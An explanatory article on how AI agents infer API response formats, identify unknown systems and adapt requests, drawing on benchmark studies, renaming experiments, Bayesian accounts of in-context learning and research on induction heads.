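# How AI Agents Infer API Response Formats, Identify Unknown Systems and Adapt to Unfamiliar Software

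## What does it mean to infer a format or identify a system?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it acts through software tools, reads the result and chooses the next action. Agents book trips, manage files and operate workplace applications, and most of this work consists of sending requests to other programs and reading the replies. Often the agent has no instructions for a program, or only outdated ones. It can often still use the program by guessing from the replies how the program arranges its data and what sort of program it is, then changing its next request to fit. Programmers do the same by hand when they have to connect to a system whose manual is missing. This skill makes agents useful with old or poorly documented software. It also matters for security, because some owners rely on outsiders not knowing how their systems work.

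### Requests, replies and schemas

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests a program accepts from other programs, together with the replies it gives. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an API as a collection of commands or endpoints. An endpoint is an address or function that accepts a particular kind of request. A weather service might have one endpoint for forecasts and another for storm warnings.

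Many APIs use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTP request consists of a method, such as GET for reading something, and a target, often with parameters, which are named settings such as a city or a date. The reply has a three-digit status code and usually some content. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), the current standard for the protocol, gives the first digit a fixed meaning. A 2 means success, a 4 means the request seems to be at fault, and a 5 means the server failed. A program that receives the unfamiliar code 471 can therefore still conclude that something was wrong with its request. Under the standard, servers should also send an explanation with most errors, and agents make heavy use of these explanations.

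The content of a reply is often in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values. For example, `{"name": "hex bolt", "quantity": 40}` has two fields, one holding text and the other a number. A schema describes the fields in a request or reply, including their names, types and allowed values. Developers commonly put schemas in a longer document called the API's specification, for which OpenAPI is a widely used standard.

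Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, treat a specification as a set of claims, each of which a request to the running service can confirm or contradict. Their example is an entry for Koel, a music streaming server, which covers the route for updating a playlist folder. The entry amounts to these claims:

- the route exists, and it takes the folder as a parameter;
- the request must include a name of at most 191 characters;
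- the service answers with code 200 or 404, and a 200 reply carries the fields `id` and `user_id`;
- the caller needs an access token.

An agent without a specification has to guess claims of this kind and check them against the service's behavior.

A response format, as used here, covers both the structure of a reply and the meaning of its fields, including units and date order. Even a complete schema can leave out meaning that the agent needs. For example, `"quantity": 40` might mean forty bolts or forty boxes of bolts, and the date 03/04/2026 falls in March or April depending on the country. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lightweight Tool Probing* that documentation describes how to call a tool but rarely shows what the tool returns. In their example, a file service has two functions, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. The handle is the value that `open` returns, but the documentation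 doesn't show what a handle looks like, so an agent may well call `read` with the file's name and fail.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a single text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model then writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to carry out. If the model writes a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

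Whatever the agent finds out about an unfamiliar service exists only as text in its prompt, and the model itself does not change. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once.

*OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool as four parts, *t* = {*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*}: its name, its documentation, its parameters and the executable function itself. The model reads *n*, *d* and *p*, but it can't see *e*. It sees only the result of each call, *r* = *e*(*args*), which is added to the text on which its next output depends. A tool is opaque when *n*, *d* and *p* don't give the agent enough information about *e* to use it well, so the agent has to infer the rest from *r*.

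### Three separate tasks

An agent working with an unfamiliar system has three tasks that are easy to confuse. Inferring the response format means working out how a reply is structured and what its fields mean. Identifying the system means using traces in its replies to work out which product, framework or kind of system it is. Security specialists call this fingerprinting. Adjusting the request means changing the next call based on the reply.

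Fielding and colleagues describe HTTP as hiding the details of how a service works behind a uniform interface, so in principle a client should seldom need to identify the system. But implementations have quirks, and ordinary software was identifying systems long before language models did. Fielding and colleagues also note that browsers and similar programs often scan the field in which a server can name its software, to work around known bugs.

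The two tasks can succeed or fail independently. An agent may read a reply correctly without knowing what system produced it, or recognise the product but misread the reply because the owner has changed the default settings. A badly formed request usually returns an error, but a misread unit or date can go unnoticed. *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents* (Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty, 2025) accounts for this in its formal model, where success depends on the actual state of the system rather than the message the agent receives. Its example is an email tool that returns "Email sent successfully" after sending the email to the wrong person.

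### An invented example: counting an inventory

Suppose that an agent has to find out how many items a warehouse's inventory service lists. The agent has permission to use the service but no description of it, only an address. It sends a plain request for the items, and the service returns code 200 with this content, in which `results` holds 20 records (the example shows one):

```
{
  "count": 57,
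  "next": 2,
  "previous": null,
  "results": [ {"id": 1001, "name": "hex bolt"}, ... ]
}
```

1. The agent works out what the fields mean. There are 20 records and a `count` of 57, so the service is probably sending its list in pages: `results` is the current page, `next` points to the following one, and `previous` is empty because this is the start. On that reading `count` is the total. This step is inferring the response format.

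2. The same four names, together, are the standard reply of Django REST framework, a popular toolkit for building APIs in the programming language Python. The agent guesses that the service uses this toolkit or copies its style. One detail fits badly, since the toolkit normally puts a full web address in `next` and here there is a bare number, so the guess should stay loose. This step is identifying the system.

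3. The toolkit's usual parameter for choosing a page is `page`, so the agent repeats its request with `page=2`. This step is adjusting the request, and it rests on the identification.

4. The service returns code 400 and a short message: unknown parameter "page", expected "page_number". The agent changes that one name and keeps the rest of the request. This is again adjusting the request. The error bears on the identification too, because a standard installation would have accepted `page`.

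5. With `page_number=2` the agent receives 20 more records, and with `page_number=3` it receives 17 and an empty `next`. The three pages add up to 57. The sum confirms the agent's reading of `count`, which belongs to inferring the response format, and the agent reports 57 items.

The agent could have answered 57 after the first reply and been right, but it would not have tested its reading of `count`. In another service, `count` might be the number of records on the page or the number of physical units in stock. The agent's guess about the toolkit was at best half right, but it was still useful because it led to a request close enough to the correct one that the agent could fix it after a single error message. The agent finished the job without determining what the system was.

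Recorded runs can follow much the same pattern. Patel and colleagues describe one from WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks. An agent had to reply to a colleague's latest email, and the reply function required the email's identifier. The agent made one up, 12345678, and received the message "Email not found." It then searched the mailbox, found the real identifier, 00000234, and sent the reply. To correct its mistake, the agent had to recognize that the identifier must come from another call, but it had no system to identify.

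### Two kinds of opacity

The inventory service was opaque only because nobody had described it, and a page of text would have removed the difficulty. Hallinan and colleagues use the term documentation opacity for cases like this, where a tool behaves in a fixed, describable way but its documentation is missing or wrong.

The benchmark paper distinguishes this from intrinsic opacity, where a tool's behaviour is too complex for anyone to describe fully. Its examples are search engines, tools that themselves run on language models, and complex simulations. A search tool may have a simple schema, taking a line of text and returning a list of documents, but its usefulness depends on how it ranks those documents, which even its makers cannot predict in every case. The agent has to learn how the tool behaves by using it, and a single reply may not be enough, because the quality of a search result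 may become clear only when the agent tries to combine it with other information. In the benchmark's tests, agents recovered most of the performance they had lost to missing documentation, but usually recovered less when the tools were intrinsically complex.

What an agent can work out about a system depends on why the system is opaque. Documentation opacity leaves a correct answer that the agent can find and check, but with intrinsic opacity the agent can only form expectations that hold more or less often.

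### Why documentation is so often missing or wrong

Systems often go undocumented for organisational reasons. According to Chandramouli and Butcher, most organisations have incomplete lists of their own APIs, even those that otherwise keep good inventories. Many teams build APIs separately, and mergers bring in more. Developers write "shadow" APIs for debugging, testing or a quick fix, and may never document them properly. "Zombie" APIs keep running after a newer system has replaced them, sometimes with no team responsible for them. Hallinan and colleagues point out that knowledge of how older systems work is often unwritten and passes from one employee to another.

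Even when a specification exists, it can fall out of date as the code changes. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä, 2026) cites several earlier counts. Kim and colleagues checked more than 1,000 specifications from APIs.guru, a public directory, and found some mismatch in almost 99% of them. That figure includes minor mismatches as well as serious ones, so a test by Ed-douibi and colleagues gives a better idea of the practical effect. Of 91 specifications from the same directory, 40% produced errors when a correct client program called the real API, though some of the errors were due to faults in the services rather than the specifications. Even a carefully maintained specification can be incomplete. Martin-Lopez and colleagues studied 40 real-world APIs and found that four out of five had rules linking one parameter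 to another that OpenAPI cannot formally express.

Tools made specifically for agents are not documented much better. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a survey of 10,831 MCP servers, reports 3,449 cases of wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 cases in which the description omits what the tool returns. In the latter cases, the agent must infer the response format even though the tool has a written description.

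### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations of the skill are available. They are compatible with one another, and the inventory example probably needs more than one of them.

Memory is the most obvious source. A model has seen a great deal of code and documentation in training, so it has expectations, called its prior, about any new reply. The guess that `page=2` would work came from this prior. RESTSpecIT, a research tool that Mazhar and colleagues describe, starts with only the name of a public API. It first has a language model guess requests from its training knowledge, then keeps those the service accepts. It can miss many of an API's routes if users do not supply examples, which suggests that memory alone gives patchy coverage.

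A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its input, with no change to its internal settings. Researchers call this in-context learning. It would explain how an agent handles field names that no other software uses, if it sees enough replies. Patel and colleagues tested something close to this by giving agents example calls instead of documentation. The agents had difficulty, especially with filling in parameter values, and success fell by up to 39% when a description generated from the examples contained incorrect information about the parameters.

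Feedback explains the step from `page` to `page_number`. The error message contained the answer, so the agent didn't need memory or a pattern. How often feedback can explain such a step depends on the service. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 500 public APIs and found that 29.8% left out explanations of their error messages (cited in Mazhar and colleagues).

The remaining candidate is training on records of tasks that involve calling tools. This might teach a model habits more than facts. For example, it might learn to look before acting, to take an identifier from an earlier reply instead of inventing one, and to change one thing at a time after an error. Mao and colleagues offer some evidence. They trained four smaller models on a larger model's successful runs, in two versions that covered the same tasks. The larger model had seen excerpts of real tool responses in one version but not in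 the other. All four models did better after training on the runs with responses, by up to 10.75 percentage points, although they had no such excerpts during the test.

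## How much of the skill is memory of other software?

A model's training data includes code, manuals, logs and forum questions covering a great many interfaces, and a new interface may closely resemble them, as the inventory service did. If most new interfaces are largely recombinations of known parts, much of what looks like inference is memory of earlier interfaces.

### Software follows conventions

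The naturalness hypothesis is the idea that human-written code is repetitive and predictable. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this idea underlies much of the work on machine learning for code. The same patterns appear in products from different companies. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) compares the interfaces of Tableau, which makes charts from business data, and Google Analytics, which measures website traffic. To filter data in either one, a program names a field, an operator such as "equals" and a value. A model that knows one of these interfaces can probably guess the outline of a request to the other, though not its exact spelling.

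A model may remember a particular API from its documentation, or it may remember the conventions that many APIs share. It can't recall the API of a company's private software if its training data contained no description of it, but the conventions still help to the extent that the company's developers followed them.

### Rebuilding a specification from an API's name

*You Can REST Now* (Decrop, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) presents RESTSpecIT, a research tool that provided an early measure of how much a model remembers about public APIs. The tool starts with only an API's name and uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2021. It produces guesses by repeatedly having the model fill in a missing part of a working request.

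RESTSpecIT recovered on average 85.05% of the documented GET routes (the addresses for reading data) and 81.05% of the query parameters on ten public APIs, with ten runs on each. These averages give every API equal weight, although some have a single route and the largest, the species database GBIF, has 20. Pooling all the routes lowers the share of routes recovered to about 78%.

The tool also reported an average of 18 nonexistent parameters per API, while the documentation of each API lists only about 16 real ones. Decrop and colleagues explain that many services ignore unknown parameters and answer the rest of the request. A successful reply therefore does not confirm that a guessed parameter exists.

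A good deal of this was probably recall of well-known APIs. Decrop and colleagues took their ten APIs from a public list, ChatGPT's suggestions and their own searches, and any API that ChatGPT can suggest also appears in the training data of a closely related model. Some of the recovered parameter names would also be very hard to guess. RESTSpecIT found most of the parameters of Datamuse, a service for finding words, including `rel_jjb`. It also found `lego`, an undocumented parameter of a service that generates random user profiles, which fills the reply with toy figures.

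The tool also found three undocumented routes in GBIF. A GBIF analyst confirmed that they were deprecated but still worked, so the model may have remembered them from older documentation or code.

Other results look more like guessing from conventions than recall. RESTSpecIT never found the route for looking up an individual brewery in a brewery database, because it tried whole numbers as identifiers and the service uses long strings of letters and digits. Decrop and colleagues expected poorer results on APIs newer than the training data, although they thought the model might still guess well from naming conventions. They did not test this separately, so their averages cannot be used to separate recall from convention.

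The 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest, since they describe an old model tested on APIs that its training data probably covered. Mazhar and colleagues have since pointed out gaps in coverage, which are another reason to treat the figures with caution.

### Giving tools names that a model expects

Experiments that change a tool's name but not its function test the role of memory more directly. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a common error in which small models call a tool that has a plausible name but isn't on the list they were given. They call this schema misalignment and attribute it to naming patterns the models learned in training. Their method, PA-Tool, renames tools and parameters to match those patterns.

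To do this, PA-Tool needs a measure of how familiar a name is to a model. Lee and colleagues use "peakedness", which they took from research on whether models have seen test answers in training. If a model has seen a text many times, its repeated attempts to produce it come out nearly the same. PA-Tool applies this to names in three steps:

1. The model reads a description of the tool and proposes a name. It does this 32 times, with some randomness, so the proposals vary.
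2. A program counts, for each proposal, how many of the others are nearly identical to it.
3. The proposal with the most near-identical neighbours becomes the tool's new name.

In symbols, the peakedness of a name *sᵢ* is

φ(*sᵢ*) = the number of other proposals *sⱼ* for which *d*(*sᵢ*, *sⱼ*) ≤ 0.2 × *ℓ*

where *d* is the edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other, and *ℓ* is the length of the longest proposal. If the longest proposal has 20 characters, names up to four edits apart count as neighbours. `get_user` and `get_users` would be neighbours, while `get_user` and `fetch_account` would not.

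The model then works with the new names, and a lookup table connects them to the original tools. The descriptions do not change.

Lee and colleagues mainly tested models that are small by current standards, with three to eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Their largest gain, 17 percentage points, came from Llama3.2-3B, which rose from 43.6% to 60.6% on questions where the right answer was that none of the listed tools would work. The 80% fall in schema misalignment errors came from a different model, Llama3.1-8B, in tests where it chose tools from a list. The effect was smaller when that model had to complete whole customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Its misalignment errors fell from 115 to 98, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

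Familiarity may not explain all of the gain, because the new names were often clearer. PA-Tool changed `Figlet`, a tool that draws text in decorative lettering, to `ascii_converter`. Three people with software experience, not knowing which names were new, found the new name easier to understand in 52.3% of their answers and the old one in 10.2%. Lee and colleagues also had two annotators rename the tools by hand to make the names more intuitive, without measuring what the model found familiar. With those names, Llama3.2-3B scored 55.2% on the questions where it had gained most, achieving about two-thirds of the 17-point gain.

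There is some evidence that peakedness increases with exposure. When Lee and colleagues trained four models repeatedly on the same tool descriptions and names, peakedness rose in all of them, by up to 25.8%. But a clear description could also lead a model to propose similar names each time, even for a tool that wasn't in its training data.

Another result suggests that the models share naming conventions rather than each having its own. In a test of telling similar tools apart, Meta's Llama3.1-8B scored 8.1 points higher with names chosen by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and 8.9 points higher with names it chose itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two models learned overlapping conventions from similar training data.

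### Reversed, random and shuffled names

Lee and colleagues also tested damaged tool names with the descriptions left intact, using versions of the tools from an existing benchmark, RoTBench. The table gives the percentage of 105 cases in which each model selected the right tool.

| Names shown to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
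| Misspelled | 33.3 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| Reversed or random letters | 28.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Shuffled among the tools | 47.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Chosen by PA-Tool | 55.2 | 62.9 | 68.6 |

These three models lost more than 16 points when a few letters in the tool names were wrong, even though the descriptions still explained what the tools did. A fourth and weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved instead, selecting the right tool in 12.4% of cases with the original names and 21.9% with shuffled ones.

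Reversed and random tool names hurt performance far more than shuffled names, which come from other tools. This is surprising, because another tool's name should mislead a model more than a meaningless one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a plausible name helps a model even when it is attached to the wrong tool.

Alternatively, the models may often have chosen correctly but written the name incorrectly. A model can easily copy `get_weather`, but it may make mistakes when copying the same letters in reverse, or correct a misspelled name when it should copy it exactly. A separate test gives this some support, showing that much of Qwen2.5-7B's difficulty was in writing an acceptable call. Its score with the original names rose from 49.5% to 78.1% when the surrounding software allowed only valid names and a fixed layout.

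Lee and colleagues found that PA-Tool helps large models less on average, which they attribute to these models making fewer schema misalignment errors. With the new names, Llama3.3-70B's score for selecting tools in RoTBench fell slightly, from 75.2% to 74.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini still gained 12.1 points on tasks that required several tools. The 80% fall and the results for damaged names come from small models only.

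### Tools called "func1"

Elder and colleagues removed the names altogether, and tested larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion weights. Their benchmark takes questions that people wrote about real databases and offers agents three different sets of tools for answering them:

- SLOT-BIRD has seven general tools, such as `filter_data` and `sort_data`, which the agent has to combine.
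- SEL-BIRD has narrower tools, including a separate one for retrieving each column of a table. The agent sees about 49 of them per question and again has to combine several.
- REST-BIRD has a specific endpoint for each question. The agent sees about 125 endpoints and has to call the right one.

The researchers replaced each tool's name with "func" and a number, did the same with the names of its arguments (the values a call supplies), and kept the descriptions. The agents' success fell by only about 3% on REST-BIRD, but almost to zero on SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD.

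Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools' descriptions. A typical REST-BIRD endpoint, according to its description, gets the "free meal count ratio for a given county". For a question about free meals in a county, that description is almost enough to identify the right endpoint, so the name adds little. With a sorting tool, the agent can learn from the description how to sort a table, but it still has to work out that the question requires sorting and when to do it. General tools leave more for the agent to work out, and names such as `filter_data` remind it of a familiar way of working with tables.

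This explanation is plausible, but the three sets differ in other ways too. With the original names, even the best agents succeeded in only 15% of cases on SLOT-BIRD and 17% on SEL-BIRD, against 50% on REST-BIRD, so a smaller drop in percentage points would bring them to zero. The two harder sets also need almost three calls per question, and each call is another chance to fail. If renaming lowered the chance of getting any one call right from 60% to 40%, success on a one-call task would fall by a third, but success on a three-call task would fall by 70%, from about 22% to 6%. The same loss of information per call could therefore cause a much larger relative drop on the two harder sets than on REST-BIRD.

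The agents could also see what each call returned and had up to ten turns, but they still did poorly on the two harder sets. Hallinan and colleagues, whose benchmark also includes anonymised functions, got better results from agents that learned from replies.

### Names matter most when other evidence is thin

Research on how models read code supports the view that the value of a name depends on what else is available. Shen and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o-mini, on working programs after renaming the variables and functions, which doesn't change how a program behaves. In one test, the model had to decide which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time with the original names, and it did just as well when placeholders such as `var0` replaced them. Its score fell to 76.11% when the names came from the program that the wrong description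 belonged to, even though the code still contained enough evidence for the right answer.

In another test, models had to state what type of data a variable held, which they could determine from the nearby code. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by no more than 3.2 points in any of three models.

People rely on names too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which misleading cues in code gave programmers a false first impression. An agent can sensibly start with a guess based on a familiar name, as long as it drops the guess when other evidence contradicts it.

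Agents can sometimes set aside, at least partly, the usual meaning of a tool's name. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) traced an internal signal that steers a model towards a particular tool, then shuffled readable names among the tools. In five of the seven models, the signal followed the name on the list the model was given rather than the name a reader would expect for that function.

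### What a lower score after renaming means

Researchers often treat a drop in performance after renaming as a sign that the model had memorised the original. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with much stronger models than the studies above used. The models read an English description of a system and wrote a formal specification of it in TLA+, a language engineers use to find design errors before building a system. The researchers gave the parts of 111 such systems random names, changed the descriptions to match and used a checking program to confirm that each renamed system still passed its tests.

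Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced a correct specification in 28.3% of attempts with the original names and 18.2% with the random ones. GPT-5 went from 9.2% to 7.0%. Most of Claude's drop came from the grading, so it isn't strong evidence of memory. The checking program looked for parts with particular names, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the description left out at least one of them. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the answers by behaviour and ignored names, which they could do for 90 tasks, Claude went from 38.4% to 35.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5 stayed at 10.9%.

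The 78 tasks with missing names show a different effect of memory. Claude passed 11.3% of its attempts on them with the original names, and each pass required it to supply names it had not been given. Many of these names are standard in TLA+, such as `TypeOK` for a routine check on data types, so Claude could have known them from convention or recalled them from the published specification. After the renaming it passed none, because the missing names were now random strings that it could not guess.

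An agent that tries `page` on an unfamiliar service is making the same kind of guess. A grader that ignores names is a fairer test of whether a model understands a system, but an API is as strict about names as the original checking program. If the service expects `page_number`, an agent that understands how pages work still needs that exact name to get the second page.

Bisharat and colleagues then tested whether renaming lowers scores even when recall cannot explain the drop. They trained copies of two open models on different halves of the tasks and tested each copy on tasks left out of this training. Renaming still lowered the score, by 4.9 points for one model and by 1.3 points, within the range of chance, for the other. A model can evidently do worse with strange names without having memorised the task. Random names are longer in the units that models read and write, which may be part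 of the reason. All the copies had also been trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks with their original names, so some of the drop may come from remembered conventions that no longer applied, which would still be memory, though not recall of the task itself.

Renaming studies can therefore show that a given model depends on familiar names for a given kind of task, and roughly how much. They do not show whether the model recalled a particular system, knew a convention or had trouble with odd strings. They also do not show that models rely on memory alone. With reversed or random names, Llama3.1-8B still selected the right tool in almost a third of cases, and the performance of Elder and colleagues' agents fell only slightly on REST-BIRD. In both tests, the models must have used the descriptions.

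A small drop does not rule out memory either, because renaming doesn't change a system's structure. If someone replaced the field names in the inventory service's reply with random letters, the reply would still contain exactly 20 records, a number larger than 20, a small number and an empty field. An agent that had seen many paged lists might recognise another one from that alone. A test that excluded this kind of memory would need software with unfamiliar structure and names.

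## How can a model work out a format from a few examples?

When neither the names nor the layout of a reply resembles anything in a model's training data, the agent can still learn the format from the reply itself. A list of 20 records, for example, gives the model 20 examples of one format, which it can pick up through in-context learning. Some researchers explain this ability as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs possible patterns against the evidence, while others study the inside of networks to find the components responsible.

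### A field called `amount`

In a hypothetical example, an agent reads the first three records from a shop service and finds the values 1999, 2499 and 999 in a field called `amount`. It has no schema, so it has to work out whether these are cents, which would make the first price 19.99, or whole units of the currency. If it guesses wrong, every total it reports will be off by a factor of 100.

Suppose the agent's prior, which it owes to the software in its training data, is 0.6 for cents and 0.4 for whole units. Suppose also that a value has a 0.5 chance of ending in 99 if the service counts in cents, because shops like prices such as 19.99, but only a 0.02 chance if it counts in whole units. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each value that ends in 99 multiplies the odds for cents by 0.5 / 0.02 = 25:

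(0.6 / 0.4) × 25 × 25 × 25 = 1.5 × 15,625 ≈ 23,400

The odds in favor of cents start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 37.5 to 1 after the first value, about 940 to 1 after the second and 23,400 to 1 after the third. By then the prior hardly matters, since an agent that started by giving cents a probability of only 0.1 would still end at about 1,700 to 1.

This near-certainty depends on the assumptions about shop prices. Where a currency has no cents in use, a shop may well charge 1999 whole units. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that half of this shop's whole-unit prices end in 99. The chance of seeing three such values under whole units is then about 0.0125 instead of 0.000008, and the odds for cents drop from 23,400 to 1 to about 15 to 1. More prices ending in 99 will not raise the odds, because a shop with that habit would produce those too. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, such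 as a product name, since a phone cable probably costs 19.99 and not 1,999.

### The Bayesian account

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied this sort of reasoning to language models to explain why GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt without being trained to do so. They argued that because a document tends to be coherent, a model in training has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the next word well. They called this hidden property the concept. Short biographies, for instance, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. If a prompt states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the concept will continue with "Polish".

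Their formula is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of every possible concept's prediction, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. With only two concepts, as in the `amount` example, the integral becomes a sum of two terms. Before the agent has seen any values, the chance that the next one ends in 99 is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.31. After the three values, it is almost exactly 0.5, because the term for whole units is now close to zero.

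Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks relative to that of the true one as examples accumulate. The model therefore needs no separate step to choose the right concept. After *n* examples, the relative weight of a concept θ has changed by a factor of exp(*n* · *rₙ*(θ)), where *rₙ*(θ) is the average logarithm of each example's probability under θ divided by its probability under the true concept. For whole units, *r* is ln(0.02 / 0.5), or about −3.2, so three examples shrink the weight by a factor of 15,625.

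A prompt made of examples is an odd document because it jumps from one person's nationality straight to another person's name, which no biography does. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the concept if each example adds more information about it than these jumps remove. They also built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts, and networks trained on it learned from examples in their prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each one. A longer record should therefore help an agent more than a shorter one, even if the agent doesn't need the extra fields.

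The theory makes two strong assumptions: that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, and that the true concept is among the candidates. For example, an agent that considers only cents and whole units cannot work out that a service counts in thousandths.

### How closely do models follow the formula?

The Bayesian account is hard to check on ordinary text. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the correct probabilities for such text, so a researcher cannot tell Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts. The more recent tests use artificial data, for which researchers can calculate the correct probabilities.

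Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on random sequences of symbols. One of their tests is a fair stand-in for a format with meaningless names. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and each value in the pair changed according to its own rule. The assignment of symbols to pairs was new in every sequence, so a network could learn in training that such pairs existed but not which pair each symbol stood for. Error was measured in extra bits per symbol, relative to a predictor that knew the rules. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian calculation had an error of 0.038 bits and networks with eight layers had 0.040. Networks with two layers and less training had errors of 0.134 to 0.143, slightly worse than a calculation that ignored the pairs (0.124).

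The researchers also tested what happens when the correct pattern is not among the candidates. They trained networks on sequences with one fixed assignment of 64 symbols to pairs, then scrambled the assignment without any signal that it had changed. The Bayesian formula predicts a persistent error of about 2.24 bits per symbol in this case, however long the sequence gets, and the networks' error was 2.31 bits. The networks behaved like Bayesian learners limited to the family of patterns they had learned, and more data did not correct the error.

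Ordinary language models follow the formula less closely. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models such as Llama-3.1-8B the results of flips of a biased coin and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling them the coin's bias in words had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Example flips worked better. Three improved the estimates considerably, although even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the skewed prior rather than to how the models updated it. The models also gave recent flips more weight than older ones. That would help an agent whose service changes its behaviour halfway through a task, but otherwise it makes too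 little use of the older evidence.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) later found faults in the updating as well. It gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, one flip per turn of a conversation. The models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but small models moved too little and large ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. An agent that made the large models' mistake with the `amount` field would treat a good guess that it is in cents as settled. In another *BayesBench* test, models saw a user's ratings of films with anonymised titles and had to infer which of four types of user it was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. An agent might similarly infer that a field is in cents and still fail to divide by 100 when it adds up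 an invoice.

### Induction heads and function vectors

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but not how. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and contains many attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens while the network processes the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that one kind of head does most of the work of in-context learning. An induction head completes the pattern

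[A][B] … [A] → [B]

If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A comes up again. It needs help from another head in an earlier layer, and the two work in sequence:

1. The earlier head attaches to each token a trace of the token before it, so B now carries the information "came after A".
2. When A appears again, the induction head searches for a token that carries this trace and finds B.
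3. It copies B into the prediction.

This works for any A and B, including strings that were not in the model's training data. If every record in a reply has the field `zq_41` directly after `id`, a model with induction heads can predict that the next record will too, even without information about what the field means.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads, which predict B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text, formed early and rather suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. Disabling these heads in small models removed much of this ability. For large models, the evidence was only correlational, and the proposal that induction heads explain the ability relied on a looser version of the mechanism, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the later ones.

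Yin and Steinhardt (2025) revised this account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which produce a compact internal code for the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this code to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, they disabled each kind of head separately and gave the models ten worked examples and a new question. Disabling function-vector heads seriously hurt performance. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest function-vector heads intact hurt performance about as much as disabling heads at random.

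The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different measures. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, at least in models above 345 million parameters. They also found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads early in training and change later, but never saw the reverse. They suggest that copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

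Later work has kept both mechanisms but blurred the boundary between them. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and whose output resembles a function vector. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identifies heads that copy whole concepts several tokens long. How much a model depends on literal copying also varies with its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reuse layers, either by duplicating them during training or by running the same ones repeatedly. Disabling induction heads impaired learning from examples more in these models than in a standard one, although function-vector heads remained important. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026),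 models with a built-in copying module copied better than ordinary models of the same size and developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models.

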